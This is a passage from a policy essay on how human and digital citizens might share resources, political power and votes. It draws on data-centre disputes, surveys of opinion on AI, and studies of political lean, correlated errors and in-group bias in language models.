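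| In proportion to living costs | 3.3 billion | $11,200 | $93 |
| In proportion to living costs | 39.6 billion | $6,100 | $51 |

With 3.3 billion digital recipients, this rule costs humans only 8% of their income. It fails if the number of recipients keeps growing, which is why Bostrom and Shulman think a basic income would require limits on AI reproduction. The rule also depends on what we mean by need. If the government spent each dollar wherever it bought the most additional life, the money would go to digital citizens first, because they are cheaper to run.

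These figures all assume that digital citizens add nothing to the government's revenue, but many of them would work. To keep the human payment at $12,100, each digital citizen would have to bring in an extra $12,100 in tax if everyone were paid equally, or $101 if payments were proportional to living costs.

Even $101 might be hard to collect from wages. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which firms keep producing digital minds until their wages fall to the cost of running them. A digital worker who earns $101 and needs all of it to keep running can't pay income tax, and a human who competes for the same job can't live on the wage. Most of the gains would go to the owners of the chips, land and power plants. Growth would therefore protect a basic income only if the government could tax those owners, some of whom might be digital citizens themselves.

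### A tiny share of a much larger total

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a far richer future. Digital minds that benefit from resources much more efficiently than humans would get 99.99% of them, and humans would get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this split about 99.99% as good as giving those digital minds everything. They suggest that humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If nobody knows in advance which side will prevail, both have reason to accept the split rather than risk getting nothing.

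The 90% figure is a guess. The Arb Research critique supposes that it rests on diminishing returns, meaning that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, but notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't say so. In an earlier paper, Bostrom suggested that future humans might find new and expensive ways to be happy, in which case accepting a small share would be a bigger sacrifice.

Whether the compromise works also depends on when it begins. For 0.01% of the total to match everything humans have today, the economy must grow 10,000-fold. That takes about 310 years at 3% a year, or a little over 13 years if output doubles every year. If humans accepted 0.01% of today's world output, each would get less than $2 a year. A workable agreement would have to guarantee humans an adequate absolute income from the start and let their percentage fall only as the total grew. Shulman and Bostrom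 say the harder problem is making sure neither side can later trample the other, a particular worry for humans if digital citizens could outvote them.

### What disputes over data centres show

Households already compete with data centres for electricity, water and land. The resulting disputes are among humans, since the computers have no votes and no recognised interests, but they show how voters react when a data centre needs the same resources as they do.

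The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put their share of American electricity at 4.4% in 2023. In Texas, developers of data centres and other large users have asked for about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the record of about 85.5 gigawatts that the state's grid has supplied at once, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Much of this demand may never appear. The utility AEP Ohio cut its forecast for large users from 30 gigawatts to 13 after it introduced a tariff that makes the biggest customers pay the costs they add.

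On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Several measures dealt with needs listed above. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

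Electricity bills are a major grievance, but it isn't clear how much data centres have raised them. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Broadband Breakfast that data centres are "one of 20 things" pushing up bills, alongside the replacement of grid equipment that is about 70 years old. If digital citizens lived in data centres, humans might blame those citizens for the whole increase.

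Most opponents of new data centres seem to object to the local burden more than to AI itself. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, based on surveys from spring 2026, half of the opponents cited resource use, while fewer cited concerns about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centres in their area, almost the same as the 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month, even though the heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. By analogy, humans who liked their digital colleagues might still vote against a new data centre for them.

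### Do these disputes follow party lines?

Local opposition crosses party lines. The Annenberg survey, conducted in June and July 2026, found majorities against nearby data centres among Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%). If the two main parties were the same size, their answers would score about 0.85 on Selway's index, so party would be a weak predictor of someone's view. *Will Nabeela Syed's data centre concerns propel her to the Illinois Senate?* (The National, 2026) describes a district where the Republican and Democratic candidates both campaigned on residents' worries. In Utah, the Republican president of the state senate lost his primary after supporting a data-centre campus of up to 9 gigawatts.

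Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found in April that most people in both parties opposed building data centres nearby, but around half of Republicans supported building them nationally, compared with under a quarter of Democrats. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters had supported local construction, but by April more than half of Republicans opposed it.

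Americans also increasingly associate the issue with the parties. According to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share who considered Republicans the party keenest to build data centres rose from 38% in January to nearly half in October. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so their other loyalties mattered more than this issue.

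These results are only partly encouraging for a mixed electorate. Opponents of a data centre today ask a company to build elsewhere or not at all. If digital citizens lived in these buildings, a moratorium on new data centres would resemble a ban on new housing, and a power cut could stop residents from running. Digital citizens would probably be more united than today's supporters of data centres, most of whom hope for jobs or tax revenue.

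### Differences within each group and needs they share

Some digital citizens might still gain from a ban on new data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that limits on construction protect existing data centres from competition and may let them charge higher rents. A digital citizen who owned its hardware could profit, as homeowners can when new housing is blocked, while one who rented would pay more. Human shareholders in existing data centres would share the owner's interest in a ban, and human construction workers would share the renter's interest in new building.

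Both groups could also divide by region. A digital citizen near a large hydroelectric dam would have little reason to care about a power shortage in Texas, and a human living near the dam might feel the same. Small, efficient digital minds would have different interests from large ones that couldn't survive a steep rise in electricity prices. Humans and digital citizens who share an employer could become allies, since human nurses and digital diagnosticians at the same hospital would both want a larger health budget. Humans who live on dividends might welcome cheap digital labour that threatens humans who live on wages.

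We could find out which differences matter by estimating what each subgroup would gain or lose from a specific proposal. A modest electricity tax might divide digital citizens with high running costs from those with low ones. A proposal to switch off every data centre at night would probably unite them, because the threat to all of them would outweigh their differences.

Both groups would also need peace. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if the usual cycle of wars and revolutions sped up to digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Secure networks would protect human bank accounts and hospitals, and protect digital citizens from alteration or mass murder. Bostrom and Shulman think attacks would be more tempting because an invader could replace a digital population, leave its hardware intact, and take over its economic output.

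Human and digital citizens would both need reliable electricity and want a stronger grid, but in a shortage they would disagree about whom to disconnect first. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, the grid operator can order large new users, including data centres, to cut their consumption in an emergency. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to leave families without heating. Even if the data centres housed digital citizens, the cuts would be defensible as long as those citizens could be paused and restarted safely, since a human who freezes to death can't be revived. But digital citizens would want backup power, protected copies and a limit on how long the pause could last.

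### When division or growth can settle a conflict

In 1994, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished conflicts over how much each side gets from conflicts in which one side must get its way entirely. The first kind is easier to settle because there is usually an amount both sides can accept. We can turn this distinction into a two-part test for human and digital citizens.

Dividing a resource between humans and digital citizens can work if the resource is divisible, the total covers both groups' minimum needs, and neither group can increase its claim after the agreement. Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Humans need at least 600 and digital citizens at least 300, which leaves 100 megawatts to bargain over. If the digital minimum grows by 10% a year, the two minimums will exceed the supply in the fourth year. The agreement must therefore limit growth in claims or provide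 for more supply.

Growth can work if new supply arrives before the shortage and both groups receive enough of it. The SunZia power line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, first sought permits in 2006 and began operating in 2026. A line that took that long would not help a region facing a shortage in four years. Voters must also support new construction. In one American poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), building more power plants was the least popular response to rising demand, preferred by only 18% of Republicans, 15% of independents and 7% of Democrats.

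Money can sometimes make it easier to compromise in a local dispute. One proposal, modelled on the cheques Alaskans receive from oil wealth, would pay people near a data centre $300 a year towards their utility bills. A payment might compensate them for higher bills or more noise, but it couldn't replace a town's only supply of drinking water. Many of the 2026 ballot measures set a maximum size or a time limit, which left room for bargaining, but five banned data centres completely.

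Disputes over deleting a digital mind seem to leave no room for compromise, since partial deletion would not be an acceptable middle ground for that mind. Storing the mind instead can turn the dispute into one about costs. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of an AI system's running budget on preserving it. A government could guarantee storage to every digital citizen and then bargain over how often and how fast each one runs. This would work only for citizens that regarded being stored and restarted as survival. If a citizen regarded an indefinite pause as death, there would still be no room for compromise.

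## Estimating whether digital citizens would vote as one bloc

The needs compared above would give digital citizens a reason to vote together on some questions, such as whether a hosting company may delete a stored mind, but not on others, such as where to build an airport. A voting bloc is a group whose members almost all vote for the same party or candidate, so to forecast one we need a reason to think that agreement on a few questions would lead digital citizens to make the same choice in elections.

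### Three reasons to vote alike

People with shared interests vote alike when a law would affect them in the same way. Coal miners of different religions may all oppose closing their mine but disagree about schools.

Shared training could lead digital citizens to agree even on issues where they have nothing at stake. Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on overlapping collections of text and then adjust them by similar methods. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, mentions the possibility that digital minds will behave very similarly for this reason. It also notes that some may have no interest in politics, in which case they might not vote.

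Digital citizens could agree to vote together without sharing interests or opinions. Those who disagree about where to put the airport could all vote for one site in return for support on electricity. Human groups struggle to enforce such bargains because the ballot is secret. Copies of one mind might find it easier because each could predict what the others would do, but this is conjecture.

The airport vote helps distinguish these explanations. If digital citizens who have never communicated nearly all choose the same site, their training is the likely cause. If they agree only after talking to one another, they are probably coordinating. If they agree about electricity but not about the airport, shared interests are enough to explain their agreement.

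### The political leanings of current models

Today's language models have nothing to gain or lose from an election, so we can learn from studies of them about the effects of shared training, but very little about the effects of interests or coordination.

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him 74 and 84 times. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results still suggest that some of the agreement came from training models to follow instructions. The researchers also tested three base models, which had learned to predict text but had not had this further training. The base version of Mixtral chose Trump 53 times out of 100, while the instruction-trained version never did.

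*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models had more similar preferences. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and used the choices to work out how highly each model ranked each outcome. They also tested 150 proposals for American policy, including abolishing the federal death penalty, and found that most models had very similar preferences. They suspect that overlapping training text is the main cause of the similarity. Their comparison with real politicians is weaker evidence, because they used a language model to guess the politicians' answers.

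More recent tests find a similar lean, with some exceptions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven fell between 19 and 39. xAI's Grok averaged −7.81, too close to zero to count as a clear lean, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models.

The lean may favour different kinds of party in different countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that six chatbots tended towards the positions of Sweden's largest party, the Social Democrats. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate on average because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled one another out. Voters with such a mixture of opinions might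 be open to offers from more than one party.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. It reports that all nine agreed on eight issues, although its table of answers to direct questions shows agreement on 11. We calculate from that table that two models took the same side 83% of the time on average. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI, which probably raises the figure. One issue was whether women should have the same rights as men, on which many human voters would also agree.

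### A bloc that agrees with most humans

Models can give similar answers to one another and still be close to average human opinion. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people, using a questionnaire about values and a set of everyday dilemmas. The models gave nearly uniform answers, while the people's varied widely. Yet the average model and the average person ranked the values in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas.

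Suppose that in a mixed electorate, 330 of 600 humans and all 400 digital citizens want the airport north of the city. Selway's index is 0.50, which suggests a serious divide, but the digital bloc has only enlarged a human majority. If 290 humans wanted the northern site, the same bloc would overrule the 310 who didn't. Even a bloc with typical human values could therefore decide any question on which humans were closely divided, and its typical values might not reassure the humans who lost.

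### Similar writing and shared mistakes

Research outside politics also finds similarity across developers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into numbers representing their meaning and measured how similar these were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

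In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation. Two answers to the same request will look similar partly because they are about the same thing. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When they repeated the time test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers included a river. Neither study had people answer the same requests, so we can't say whether models are more repetitive than humans, and metaphors are a poor guide to how models would vote.

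Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because models that answer correctly will agree anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Together with the converging rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, this suggests that digital citizens might become more alike as they became more capable.

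### How many independent votes?

A million voters who think alike don't provide a million separate judgements. Statisticians estimate the number of independent votes with the formula

independent votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

where N is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between the votes of any two of them. If r is 0, one person's vote tells us nothing about another's, and the result is N. If r is 1, everyone always votes the same way, and the result is 1.

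If each vote has variance s², the average of N votes has variance s² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N, and the average of M independent votes has variance s² / M. Setting these equal and solving for M gives the formula. Adding more voters averages out their individual quirks but not an influence they share.

To see what r means, imagine a long series of yes-or-no questions on which each voter is equally likely to take either side. Two voters then agree on a fraction (1 + r) / 2 of the questions. For one million voters, this gives:

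| r | How often two voters agree | Independent votes | Typical margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10 | 316,000 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 | 707,000 |

A high r makes a group more likely to swing an election. It doesn't reduce the group's power, because officials would still count all million ballots. With r at 0.01, nobody comparing two voters would notice that they were more alike than strangers, yet the typical margin (one standard deviation) is a hundred times larger than with independent voters. When r is positive, the group's votes are equivalent to at most 1/r independent votes, however many voters are added. Ten million voters with an r of 0.5 are equivalent to only about two independent voters.

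Researchers already apply the formula to panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Comparable human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, though Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. These models were more accurate than smaller ones, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

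We can't use these values of r to forecast elections, because they measure errors on questions with an accepted answer. The 83% agreement in the study by Alali and colleagues is closer to politics. If each side had been equally likely on every question, 83% agreement would imply an r of about 0.65. But on many of the questions one side was much more likely than the other, so models could agree without having much else in common.

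### Estimating r for digital citizens

A better estimate would start with a random sample of digital citizens and a few hundred real ballot questions, including many unrelated to digital interests. Kohli's results stabilised after about 200 items. Each citizen would answer without consulting the others. Researchers would record each yes as 1 and each no as 0, calculate the correlation between each pair of citizens' answers, and take the average. They could then let the citizens talk and repeat the test to see how much coordination raised the average.

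The average correlation, r, can hide organised blocs. Suppose half of digital citizens belong to one disciplined party, half belong to another, and the parties oppose each other on everything. The correlation is 1 within each party and −1 between them, so r is almost 0, the same as for a million independent voters. Kohli also uses a check that would detect these blocs. It divides N by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which measures how much of the voting follows a single line of division, and gives 1 for the two parties.

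Researchers would also need to measure r among humans, whose votes are correlated too, and between humans and digital citizens. If all three figures were equally high, the country would have a broad consensus. The human/digital divide would matter most if digital citizens agreed with one another much more than they agreed with humans.

### What a model's answer proves

A poll of language models is weaker evidence than a poll of people, partly because the models' answers depend so much on wording. Alali and colleagues asked each question in several ways, sometimes adding an opposing argument or translating the question. The model's position stayed the same in only 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues and Mistral on 19. The language of the question had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the country whose language the researchers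 used. Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose different emojis when asked repeatedly about the same message, although they were consistent in mathematics.

Models can also adopt opinions on request. The chatbots in the Swedish study generally followed instructions to write for or against a party. But Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which models assigned to one side of a debate drifted back towards their usual left-leaning view. An instruction can evidently change what a model writes without removing its default view, and it is unclear whether the instruction or the default would determine how a digital citizen votes in private.

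Potter and colleagues designed their voting prompt so that models would always choose a candidate. In a separate test without that pressure, models declined 35.6% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's. A model recorded as a firm supporter when forced to choose might therefore abstain in a real election. If 95% of digital voters backed one party but only a tenth of digital citizens voted, their unity would matter much less.

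Finally, a model's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking of outcomes could predict 94% of the further choices made by seven models, including 92% of those about policy. But it also found a gap between such rankings and the models' behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of this gap depends on how researchers ask about preferences.

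*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models act by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks involved answering questions, the rankings of two models typically had a correlation of about 0.79. For professional work, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs of models had rankings with almost nothing in common. Choosing a task is very different from choosing a government, but the result suggests that agreement on easy questions may overstate agreement on more demanding choices.

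### What would divide digital voters

Digital citizens built by different developers could vote differently. In a study by Alali and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it. The developer seems to matter less for ordinary mistakes, though. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were correlated about as strongly among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40).

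Market shares would matter too. Suppose that r is 0.9 between digital citizens from the same developer and 0.2 between those from different developers. If ten developers have equal shares, the overall r is 0.27, which allows at most 3.7 independent votes. If one developer has 80% of digital citizens and another has 20%, r rises to 0.68 and the maximum falls to 1.5. Developers could also train their systems to differ, a remedy we consider later.

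A digital citizen's memories might influence its vote more than its developer does. Most experiments begin with a blank conversation, whereas a digital citizen might remember ten years of work, friendships and disappointments. If translating a question can change a model's answer, a decade in Athens or Istanbul could plausibly change it more. But shared memories can also unite people, and digital citizens who all remembered the same mass deletion might vote together for a long time.

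Digital citizens would have different interests if they did different jobs. The models tested by Wang and colleagues tended to choose professional and technical work and to avoid real estate. If digital citizens could pick their careers and had similar tastes, they might end up in the same industries, and occupation would then divide them less than it divides humans.

Emulations would start with the political views of the people they copy. Emulations of a thousand randomly chosen people would at first disagree as much as the originals did, while a thousand emulations of one person would agree about nearly everything. The first people emulated probably wouldn't be a random sample, since companies might choose valuable workers and rich people might pay to be included. Emulations might also keep their old views on religion or taxes while siding with AI systems on the cost of electricity.

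### Voting for oneself or for an owner

All of this assumes that digital citizens vote according to their own views, but they might instead vote as an owner or user tells them to. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every human an AI agent that would vote on each law according to that person's preferences. Political equality would survive because everyone would have exactly one agent. These agents would be representatives rather than citizens, and they would be as divided as the humans they served.

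If digital citizens could vote but their owners controlled how they voted, a person with 1,000 digital workers would in effect have 1,001 votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises a related concern about organisations that make decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. If AI agents gained enough voting power in these organisations, the results might reflect the preferences of the few companies operating the models. With owners in control, the main conflict would be between people who controlled many votes and people who controlled one, though the ballots alone might make it look like a conflict between humans and digital citizens.

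One test of whether a digital citizen votes on its owner's instructions is to see how it votes after moving to a new owner. If its vote changed with every move, even though its work and living costs stayed the same, it would probably be following instructions. A secret ballot would provide a second test, since owners can't reliably enforce instructions if they never learn how anyone voted. Neither test would detect an owner who had shaped a digital citizen's opinions through training, because that citizen would be voting sincerely, like a person who holds the views of the school that educated them.

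### Observations that would favour each forecast

The evidence so far gives some support to a forecast between the extremes. Digital citizens would probably vote together when their survival or running costs were at stake, and AI systems would start with similar opinions on many other questions. Whether they formed a lasting bloc would depend on how much their opinions diverged with experience and which issues decided their choice of party. Confidence in this forecast should be low because nobody has observed AI systems with lasting memories, property and a vote.

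| What to observe | Favours a single bloc | Favours divided digital voters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on airports, schools and other issues without a digital interest | Digital citizens agree with one another far more than with humans | They divide in about the same proportions as humans |
| Agreement after years of separate experience | Stays high | Falls steadily |
| Systems from different developers | Vote alike | Support different parties |
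| Discussion before a vote | Scattered opinions become unanimous | Opinions stay scattered |
| A change of job | Has no effect on voting | Changes votes on taxes, wages and regulation |
| A party that is good for a digital citizen's income but bad on digital rights | Almost no digital citizen supports it | Many do |

The last observation would be the most informative, because voters have to accept or reject a party's whole programme. Digital citizens could disagree about nine issues out of ten and still form a bloc if the tenth always decided their vote. A trial election could test this by offering digital voters a party that would raise their incomes but make inactive minds slightly easier to delete, then varying the size of the raise until some changed sides.

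## Gauging identity and hostility between humans and AI systems

Some voters reject a party that would make them better off because they dislike the people who support it. If humans and digital citizens disliked each other this much, they could vote as opposing blocs even on issues where their interests matched. Psychologists know a good deal about how humans come to identify with one group and turn against another, but very little about whether AI systems could do the same. The few relevant experiments are easy to overinterpret.

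### Favouring a group for almost no reason

In 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, published experiments on how little it takes for people to favour their own group. He asked schoolboys to estimate numbers of dots, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and then put them into two groups. The boys thought the groups reflected their answers, but Tajfel had assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself.

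Most boys favoured their own group and cared about keeping it ahead. One set of choices ranged from 7 points for a boy in the same group and 1 for a boy in the other, to 19 for the first and 25 for the second. The last option gave both recipients the most points, but the boys tended to stop well short of it. Later experimenters produced favouritism with coin flips and coloured name tags, as Jackson, Castelo and Gray note in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020).

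Tajfel and John Turner explained these results with social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. But Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that people often favour their own group without wishing the other any harm. Giving a stranger a few pence less is also much milder than wanting to take away their vote.

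Still, the difference between having a body and running in a data centre is far greater than a preference for Klee's paintings, so we should expect many humans to favour humans at least mildly, even without any conflict over electricity or jobs.

### How aligned identities intensify dislike

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side, beyond disagreement over policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate their own party and the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and subtract the second rating from the first. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2022) calculated in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* that the average gap among American partisans grew from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

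Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that much of this growth came from social sorting. Americans' party, religion, race and ideology now line up more than they used to, so a party's defeat feels to its supporters like a defeat for their other identities too. Their opinions on policy have moved apart much less. In an earlier article, *A Cross-Cutting Calm* (2016), Mason found that people with aligned identities reacted more angrily to threats against their party than people whose identities pulled in different directions. This finding applies Lipset's idea of cross-pressure to emotion. Some of the influence may run the other way, since people who already dislike the other party can choose churches and friends that fit their politics.

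In a mixed electorate, researchers could ask humans and digital citizens to rate their own group and the other, then compare that gap with the gap between their ratings of their own party and the opposing one. Suppose humans rate humans at 75 and digital citizens at 45, a gap of 30 points. If the same people rate the opposing party 55 points below their own, party is still the deeper division.

Survey questions about AI would need careful wording. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found in 2019 that when Americans rate the other party, they tend to think of its politicians, whom they dislike more than its ordinary voters. Someone asked to rate "AI" today might similarly be thinking of a chatbot, a technology company or a lost job.

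### What Americans think of AI systems

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results from late 2024, when 1,099 American adults answered. Of those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. When asked whether sentient AI already exists, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. In the 2023 survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

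A person might support a ban because sentient AI could be dangerous or because it could suffer, so support is not necessarily a sign of hostility. The two worries may go together. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and these people showed both less moral concern for AI and less fear of it than the first sample. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in moral concern.

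The survey also contains weak evidence of a political split. We estimate from the published comparison of the two samples that political orientation made almost no difference to moral concern for AI. But support for treating sentient AI well was about 0.16 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale. This difference is small and comes from a statistical model designed for another purpose.

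Polls from 2026 measure opinions of AI as a technology rather than as a possible citizen. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw at least some risk to society. The parties differed more on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government regulated AI too little. If the parties were the same size, those answers would score about 0.76 on Selway's index, so party would still predict opinion only weakly.

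Republicans and Democrats appear to be moving apart on AI. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Yet conservatives in the AIMS data were slightly less supportive of good treatment for sentient AI. The party friendlier to AI companies might therefore be less supportive of digital citizens. A Republican investor in data centres and a Democratic campaigner for AI rights could both welcome more AI systems but agree on little else.

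Religion could also divide people. Some of the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* expected beliefs about the soul to lead people to deny that a computer has a mind. The AIMS report gives its respondents' religions but doesn't break down their answers by religion, so it can't be used to test this. If people did split the same way over religion, party and digital minds, Mason's work suggests that the two sides would dislike each other more than any one of those disagreements could explain.

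### Could robots bring humans together?

People who feel threatened by robots might become more hostile to everyone competing for the remaining jobs, or they might see other humans as more like themselves. Jackson and colleagues tested these predictions in six studies with more than 3,000 participants.

In one study, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and members of other races, religions and sexual orientations as politicians, doctors or a child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles. That half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

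In another study, 729 people shared out bonuses among workers in an imaginary community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average (a typical bonus was about $100). When some of the workers were robots, the gap fell to $1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance. Participants had read that the robots lived beside humans with roughly equal status, so the effect didn't depend on presenting robots as a threat.

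The last two studies tested whether a stronger sense of common humanity explained the change. Thinking about robots made people identify with more human groups, and people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced. But in the first of these studies, thinking about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. The researchers suspect that an unusual sorting task distracted participants. The effect returned in the final study. Across all six studies, the average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

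But when Jackson and colleagues compared 37 countries, they found that explicit prejudice had grown more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that the effect depends on what people picture. A humanoid robot looks like a member of another group and makes humans seem alike, while a self-checkout machine makes people think of job losses, which they may blame on immigrants.

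Digital citizens would resemble the humanoid robot more than the checkout machine, since they would have names, opinions and votes. Greater human solidarity could leave them with fewer human allies, because it softens the divisions of race, religion and class that could produce such alliances. If rich and poor humans stopped quarrelling because both thought of themselves mainly as humans, human politics would be calmer but the divide between humans and digital citizens would be sharper.

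### Do AI systems favour other AI systems?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that another model has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then saw each pair of descriptions in both orders, without being told who had written which, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. For comparison, 13 human research assistants judged some of the same pairs.

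| Descriptions by | Item | Models chose the AI version | Humans chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is very large. If the AI versions were simply better written, humans should have preferred them too, and for products they didn't. But only six people judged each type of item, and they were not real customers. All five models are now old.

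Models may favour AI-written text for reasons other than loyalty to other AI systems. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which the style of a model's prose makes the product seem better. They add that human writing may contain signs of the author's class or nationality, so the models could be reproducing ordinary human prejudice. Familiarity is another possible explanation. A later analysis of the same data cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

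That later analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage for a model's own work was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Żatuchin estimates that the data would very probably have revealed an advantage of five points but could have missed one of three or less.

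The order of the texts often mattered more than their content. In the median test with a recorded order, the model chose whichever text came first, or whichever came second, for 40% of the items. Group loyalty is an unlikely explanation for those choices.

These models' shared preference does not show that they had a group identity. In social identity theory, people with a group identity know which group they belong to, care about belonging to it, and compare it with other groups. The models had no information about authorship, and nothing in the experiment required them to think of themselves as AI systems.

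Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing identity in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of those with further training, praised "we" and disparaged outsiders. But a base model continues a sentence as a likely human author would, so the "we" it praises could be a group of humans, such as nurses or Norwegians.

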